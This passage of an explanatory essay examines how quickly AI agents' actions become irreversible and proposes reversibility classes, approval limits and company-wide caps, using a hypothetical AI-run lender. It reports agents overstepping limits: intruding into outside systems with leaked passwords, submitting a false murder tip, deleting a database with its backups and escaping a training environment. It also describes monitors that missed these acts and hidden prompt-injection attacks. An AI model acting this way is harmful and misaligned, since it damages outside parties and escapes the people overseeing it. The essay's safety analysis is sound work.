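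In another case, a model uploaded a harmful software package to a public library that programmers use. The library's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords leaked from that system to get into the company's database. Removing the package protected only people who had not yet downloaded it.

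### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, another Claude model was trying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form that the Philadelphia police use to collect information about unsolved murders. The model filled it in, indicating that it might know something about a case. Police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

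They then found the tip in the site's records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so there was little to repair. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person, and an explanation 81 days later would not have undone either. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal tests.

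| Event | Duration of the activity | Time until someone noticed | What people restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Moments after the opening, but not the cause | Trades in 6 of 154 shares |
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | 10 minutes at most | All the data, after two days |
| Intrusions at Anthropic | 10 to 34 hours per run | Up to six months or more | Public library cleared of the harmful package within about an hour |
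| False tip | One web form | Up to 81 days | Nothing to restore |

### What shortens the time available

Speed is one danger, since no manager could have interrupted a nine-second deletion. Lack of monitoring is another. The Anthropic runs lasted for hours, so someone watching could have stopped them. They weren't stopped sooner because nobody was looking, and slower agents would not have fixed that.

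Identical agents can also make the same mistake at the same time. The model that attacked the company with the unlucky name did so in four separate runs of the same test. It recognised at some point in each run that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Mistakes that many organisations make at once can cause irreversible harm even if they are no more frequent than independent ones. Suppose 200 companies each have a 1% chance per week that an agent deletes their database, and a hosting company can recover ten databases a week before the erased data is overwritten. If the faults are independent, about two companies lose their database in a typical week, and the number almost never exceeds ten. If all 200 use copies of one agent and the same fault strikes them together, they all lose their databases in one week out of 100, and the hosting company can recover only ten.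 The average number of deletions is the same, but the shared fault raises the proportion that are irreversible from almost none to 95%.

The harm can spread further when one agent's action sets off others. Suppose a factory's purchasing agent orders 1,000 tonnes of steel instead of 100. The supplier's agent accepts and orders iron ore, and a carrier's agent books two ships. An hour later the factory's manager spots the mistake and cancels the steel order. The ore is still on order and the ships are still booked, and the companies providing them may have turned other customers away. Each contract adds someone who has acted on the mistake and would have to agree to undo it. The software package spread in a similar way. The security company's scanner installed new packages automatically, so no employee had to make a mistake for the model to get in.

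Hasty repairs can make things worse, as Knight's engineers found. Abdelwahab thinks agents are especially prone to this because they tend to keep going after noticing a mistake, while people tend to stop and ask for help.

### What gives people more time

Complete records can keep a harm reversible for longer if people can rebuild the earlier state from them. Crane could reconstruct some bookings because payment companies and email services had their own copies of the details. Records also allowed Anthropic to find a January intrusion in August, but they had been available all along and could have shortened detection only if someone had read them sooner. Knight had a record of its trades, but that did not oblige anyone to reverse them.

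Quick shutdown would have helped Knight much more. If its losses grew steadily, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. Knight already had automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router that failed. Shutdown doesn't help when a single action does all the damage, as happened at PocketOS.

Some steps stay slow no matter how fast the agents work. An agent can order a tank of chemicals in a second, but the lorry may take a day to arrive, and the driver can turn back before then. If agents negotiate a large merger between two American companies overnight, the companies usually still have to wait before combining.

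A delay is useful only if someone has the power to act during it. Knight Capital's trades took three days to settle, so the exchanges had time to cancel many more of them, but their rules didn't allow it. Delays also cost money, so companies have a reason to remove them. For example, a factory can save a wage by letting agents accept deliveries without a person at the gate, but it then loses its last chance to send a lorry back.

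### Small harms, slow detection

An optimist can point out that people repaired much of the recorded harm and that most of it was small. PocketOS recovered its data, and a spam filter caught the false tip. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found only four incidents this serious, involving seven runs. That count excludes a separate incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a simulation of the software package incident, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the model involved in the original. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this sort of behaviour.

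A pessimist can reply that detection was already slow. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intruder. Anthropic began looking only because a competitor had published its own incident, and its first search missed a case. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the package incident even if it had been running, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

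Both are right about the record. The intrusions stayed fairly small mainly because the models were looking for a hidden test answer. The models would have had months to do more. Taking three months to detect a problem can be too long by itself, as it would be in the bank example if the number of wrong accounts doubled faster than about every two weeks.

The record probably understates the harm. A firm will notice a deleted database by the next morning, but it may never discover that its data was copied. Anthropic could search its transcripts with its own models and had a public reputation to protect, whereas a small firm that lets agents run its accounts may keep few logs and have nobody to read them.

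### Whether an AI-run firm could gain lasting power

None of these cases shows an AI-run firm gaining lasting power over a market or a government. Those 45 minutes left Knight much weaker, and it lost its independence within a year. The agent at PocketOS was trying to fix a login. In the four incidents it examined, Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, hidden what they did or pursued anything beyond the assigned test.

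Any account of how such a firm might gain lasting power is therefore a projection. Speed seems more likely to matter in markets. In Arthur's model, lock-in takes 121 buyers on average, which is four months at one purchase a day. If software agents choose on people's behalf at a rate of one purchase a minute, it takes two hours, whereas even the European Commission's order on WhatsApp took months. But lock-in this fast requires agents on both sides of the sale and a market like the one Arthur describes. Agents might also weaken lock-in, because they could compare suppliers every night and do the work of moving a customer's data.

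Political power depends on more steps that agents can't speed up. A ruling party's agents can draft judicial appointments quickly, but that doesn't make judges retire any sooner. However, a parliament can add seats to a court with a single law, and agents could have the bill ready for a vote the same day.

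## Limiting an AI-run organisation by how reversible its actions are

The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's data in nine seconds, so a rule against such deletions has to apply before an agent acts. Having a person approve every step would meet that requirement but remove most of the reason for using agents. A company can instead let its agents do whatever people could undo in time, and hold back the rest. To do this, the company needs to know whether anyone could reverse each kind of action, and for how long.

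### Five classes of action

Agents act through tools, which are commands such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes assigning each tool to one of five classes, each with a default rule.

| Class | What recovery would take | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then tell someone |
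| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost, leads to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

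1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, where the actor can get at it.
2. The actor can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The deletion at PocketOS failed the second condition, because only Railway could restore the data. By the next morning it had failed the third too, since the missing bookings were disrupting the rental firms.

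An action's class can depend on the details of the command. A database tool may read one customer's address or erase the whole customer list, so the rules classify each request by what it would do. If an action has several effects, the least reversible one determines the class, and an action the rules don't cover counts as R4. The classification relies on the tool working as requested, so it doesn't protect against a program like Knight Capital's, which kept trading when it should have stopped.

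These categories also leave out how serious the harm is. A birthday greeting to a customer counts as irreversible, while a price increase may count as compensable, even though the price increase could do far more damage. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and want companies to judge severity separately.

### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, the least reversible class. R4 therefore contains more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. These figures count each tool once, though a company's agents may use some constantly and others never.

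The labels are drafts, written with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, only 75 of his ratings matched the registry. He rated 67 tools as less reversible than their labels and six as more reversible. He mostly agreed with the labels at the two ends of the scale, keeping 28 of the 34 tools labelled R0 and 30 of the 34 labelled R4 in their class, but he kept only one of the 31 tools labelled R1.

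This is weak evidence about which ratings are correct. Sufi helped write the paper, and he approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI suggested them. At least one suggestion was plainly wrong. But the direction of the disagreement should worry a company that relies on such labels, because R1 is the class that lets an agent change things without asking.

The two researchers also tested whether undoing an action works. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. A more careful method, which compared the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. If both had changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

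Databases had the same problem. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action destroyed the new row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the earlier state would have passed. In Git, a system programmers use to track changes, the standard way to undo the agent's latest change removed a colleague's later change and left the agent's in place.

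Full reparation in the Chorzów sense would keep the colleague's paragraph, which had nothing to do with the agent's mistake. Restoring a backup only brings back the situation before the mistake, and this becomes a worse substitute for full reparation as people do more work after the mistake.

Researchers have paid little attention to undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 covered retrieving stored information, but only 27 offered any kind of rollback. Those 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own memory or make up for a half-finished task, so even fewer can reverse a payment or another effect on the outside world.

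*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) found a similar gap in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent had done, but only two clearly showed a way to recover from its mistakes, and only one clearly showed a way for people to challenge its actions. Companies may have recovery tools that they don't describe in public, so these counts don't show how often recovery is possible in practice.

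Ding and colleagues want each action linked to the stored information that justified it. Suppose an agent at a lender wrongly notes that a local factory has closed, and over the next month it refuses loans to 300 people who work there. Correcting the note doesn't reverse those refusals, but the links let the lender find and reconsider all 300 applications without rechecking every refusal from that month.

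### An AI-run lender

Suppose a New York lender uses AI agents to set interest rates, decide on applications, manage customer data and look for companies to buy. Its twelve employees don't review ordinary decisions, and they want to decide what the agents may do alone. The figures below are invented, but a real lender could estimate its own from past complaints and lawsuits.

| Action | Time to irreversibility | Correction lag if the agent simply acts | Rule |
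|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the rate on new loans by up to half a percentage point | 6 years | 5 weeks | Act freely |
| Refuse a loan | 7 days | 3 weeks | Act with a delay |
| Sell customer data | 10 minutes | 1 month | Ask a person first |
| Buy a rival | 3 months | 5 years | Seek outside clearance first |

If an agent raises the interest rate by mistake, the lender can refund the extra interest for the six years it keeps its records. A monthly audit finds and corrects such mistakes within five weeks. Half a point on a $5,000 loan comes to $25 a year, or about $2.40 in five weeks, so hardly any borrower will suffer lasting harm before the refund arrives. The limit on the size of the increase is essential because twenty extra points would cost the same borrower $1,000 a year, and a refund would not restore an apartment lost as a result.

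Refusing a loan leaves less time to correct a mistake. An applicant may need the money for a deposit on an apartment that the landlord will hold for seven days. The lender usually takes three weeks to settle a complaint, by which time someone else will have moved in. The half rule from process safety allows half of the seven days, or three and a half, so the lender tells the applicant of the refusal at once but keeps her application open for three days. If she objects, a person with the power to approve the loan must decide within those three days, and pay out by then if the refusal was wrong. Waiting three days to tell her would use up nearly half of her time without giving her a chance to object.

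If a lender's AI agent sells customer data, the buyer can copy it into its own systems within ten minutes, but the lender might not learn that the sale was improper until customers complain a month later. The agent must therefore get a person's approval before it sends anything. A waiting period without approval would help only if someone examined the sale during it.

Buying a rival takes longer to become irreversible, because the lender needs about three months to combine the two companies' staff and systems. But a lawsuit to separate them could take five years. An employee's approval is a poor safeguard, since the lender gains from weaker competition while borrowers lose. Someone outside the lender should therefore decide, as already happens with mergers large enough to fall under the waiting rules. Outside clearance would also be safer for a sale of customer data if the manager who approves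 it gets a bonus for the sale.

The time limits show how long a mistake can still be remedied, which the five classes do not. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme treats a message deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible, but ignores a notification that merely accompanies some other change. A refusal letter could be either. If it counts as a deliberate message, a person would have to approve every refusal, even though the lender can still make up for a mistaken one within the week.

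### Stopping a model

If an agent breaks these rules, someone has to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system refuses the job's next request to the model. The delay occurs because the permission check relies on temporarily stored earlier answers, and OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate. The models also stop if Control Room fails or someone tampers with it.

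That is a sensible design for irreversible harm, because the models can't keep running unsupervised if the safeguard fails. However, Control Room covers only OpenAI's research. The company has separate arrangements for the models it sells, so a lender using one of those models could not rely on the 35 seconds.

The 35 seconds are also only the last part of the correction lag. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures that OpenAI announced in August. Its monitoring tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work. Including the halt itself, the whole process could take an hour and 35 seconds, so making the halt instant would shorten it by about 1%. Letting the monitor pause a job directly, as OpenAI now does for some risks, can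 save far more time.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of its training environment and ran on the internet for two and a half hours. If the lender's agents started an improper sale of customer data and stopping them took as long, the buyer would have had the data for more than two hours. Even stopping them after 35 seconds wouldn't recall data they had already sent.

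### Reporting an incident

The deadlines in AI laws are much longer, and they are for something else.

| Rule | When the clock starts | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | Someone or something decides to intervene | The model's output stops within 35 seconds |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer establishes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | The developer reports it within 72 hours |
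| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | The developer reports it within 15 days |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | The provider learns of a serious incident | The provider reports it within 15 days, or sooner in the worst cases |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White list the 72-hour rule among the Act's marked differences from the Californian law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

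The EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if there is a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems, so the deadlines may take effect later than the Act planned.

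At best, a report completes the first part of the lag before correction, because an official then knows that something has happened. Someone still has to establish the cause, decide what to do and carry it out. Under the RAISE Act, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to other agencies. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to report, and up to $3 million for later violations. But the reporting rules don't let the office stop a model or order anyone to repair the damage.

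Most of the incidents on the Act's list have also caused harm by the time anyone must report them. Three of the four kinds require that someone has already been hurt or killed, or that a catastrophic risk has come about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That report could arrive in time to prevent harm.

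The Act's 72-hour clock also starts late. One of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in January 2026, but the company didn't discover this until August. If the incident had met the Act's definition, the 72 hours would have begun only in August.

Reports can still protect other people, because the same fault may exist at other companies. Officials who learn of the fault can warn those companies, as the FAA warned pilots after the first 737 MAX crash. But the RAISE Act covers developers of the largest models, trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a lender that only uses such a model has no duty to report under the Act. An improper sale of customer data would also rarely meet the Act's definition of an incident.

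### Too many requests for approval

The most obvious problem with the lender's rules is that people may have to make too many decisions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to recordings of agents at work. It would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. If the lender's agents did 1,000 such jobs a day and each request took a minute, answering them would take more than 26 hours of staff time a day and occupy over a quarter of the lender's staff. Shi and DiFranzo warn that people who face constant requests get tired and start to approve them out of habit, so their approval would no longer protect anyone.

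The five-class scheme offered more protection than a simpler rule that asks before an agent changes anything. Some of the recordings contained attacks, which were hidden instructions meant to make the agent do something harmful. The simpler rule would have held back 18 of 29 identifiable attack actions and asked 1,895 times in the harmless runs. The five-class scheme would have held back all 29 with nine more requests. The whole improvement came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. A rule that asked only before the most serious actions would have made 1,087 requests but missed 20 of the attacks.

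Some of this burden is avoidable. About 96% of the requests came from customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Many such tasks involve changing a booking or an order, and a company can often make up for a mistake at a known cost. Managers could approve a budget for these mistakes in advance, as R2 allows, but the test didn't include one, so we don't know how many requests it would remove. The lender's managers could also approve the wording and recipients of its payment reminders once, instead of approving every message.

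Another option is to make the agent pause only if the user left out necessary information, it can't confirm that an earlier step worked, or nobody has authorised a binding commitment, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose in *Designing for Doubt*. An agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" would have to ask which Sarah, how much and why. Across 144 scenarios and seven model families, these checks blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions and scored between 75% and 92% for usability when the user had authorised the task. A company can adjust the checks to block more actions or interrupt less often.

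About one hazardous action in ten still got through. That may be acceptable for interest rates, where the monthly audit would catch the mistake, but it is far too many for sales of customer data. The lender could use these checks for its reversible actions, leaving its staff fewer decisions to make and more time for each.

### Small steps that add up

Agents could also follow every rule and still cause irreversible harm. If the lender's agents raise rates by half a point every day for 20 days, each increase is within the limit, but new borrowers end up paying ten points more. Or the agents might buy a rival's loans one at a time. The lender could resell any one of them, but after 10,000 purchases the rival may have no business left, and nobody outside the lender will have approved any of the purchases.

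Some safeguards already check combinations of actions. Reading customer records and sending an email may each be harmless, but together they can leak data. Once an agent has read data, the software that Waghmare and Sufi tested treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. OpenAI has a monitor for long tasks that checks everything the agent has done so far. It can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

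Both safeguards work within a single session or task. The lender's rate increases might come from 20 separate tasks, and its loan purchases from hundreds of agents. The lender therefore needs company-wide limits, such as raising rates by no more than one percentage point in any 30 days, or buying no more than 2% of any rival's loans in a year. These limits should depend on when the combined effect would become hard to undo. They also have to cover agents in every department, or one department could make a purchase that another may not.

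### Backups that disappear with the original

A backup can make an action reversible only if the backup survives the action. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the usual backups along with the live database. Waghmare and Sufi's rules therefore require confirmation, before the agent acts, that a copy exists. Without that confirmation, the action returns to its original class. In their tests, the system withheld the edit every time no copy was available.

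But the software only checks that someone has confirmed the copy. It can't verify that the copy is complete, or that the same command won't delete it. The lender should therefore keep its copies in an account that the agents can't change, and regularly try to restore the data from them, timing each attempt. Loan records that take four days to restore are of little use to an applicant whose landlord will wait only three.

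As with the leaked medical records, even a complete backup does nothing about what outsiders have learned.

### Rivals that refuse to wait

A lender that follows these rules may lose business to one that doesn't. AI developers have had the same concern. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

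OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the leading developers to act jointly and for governments to change developers' incentives and help them monitor and coordinate. If each developer would accept a delay only when the others did too, a common rule could get them all to delay. That argument could be right even though a company that has already slowed down has an obvious interest in rules that slow its competitors.

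The cost to the lender depends on which action is limited. Approved applicants get their money at once, so the three-day rule for refusals shouldn't drive them to a faster competitor. The lender pays only for the staff who review objections, and it gains some good customers whom its agents had wrongly turned away. A lender would find it harder to keep limiting sales of customer data voluntarily, because a competitor that sells freely can use the income to offer cheaper loans. A legal requirement for all lenders would remove that advantage, just as merger law makes a company's competitors wait too.
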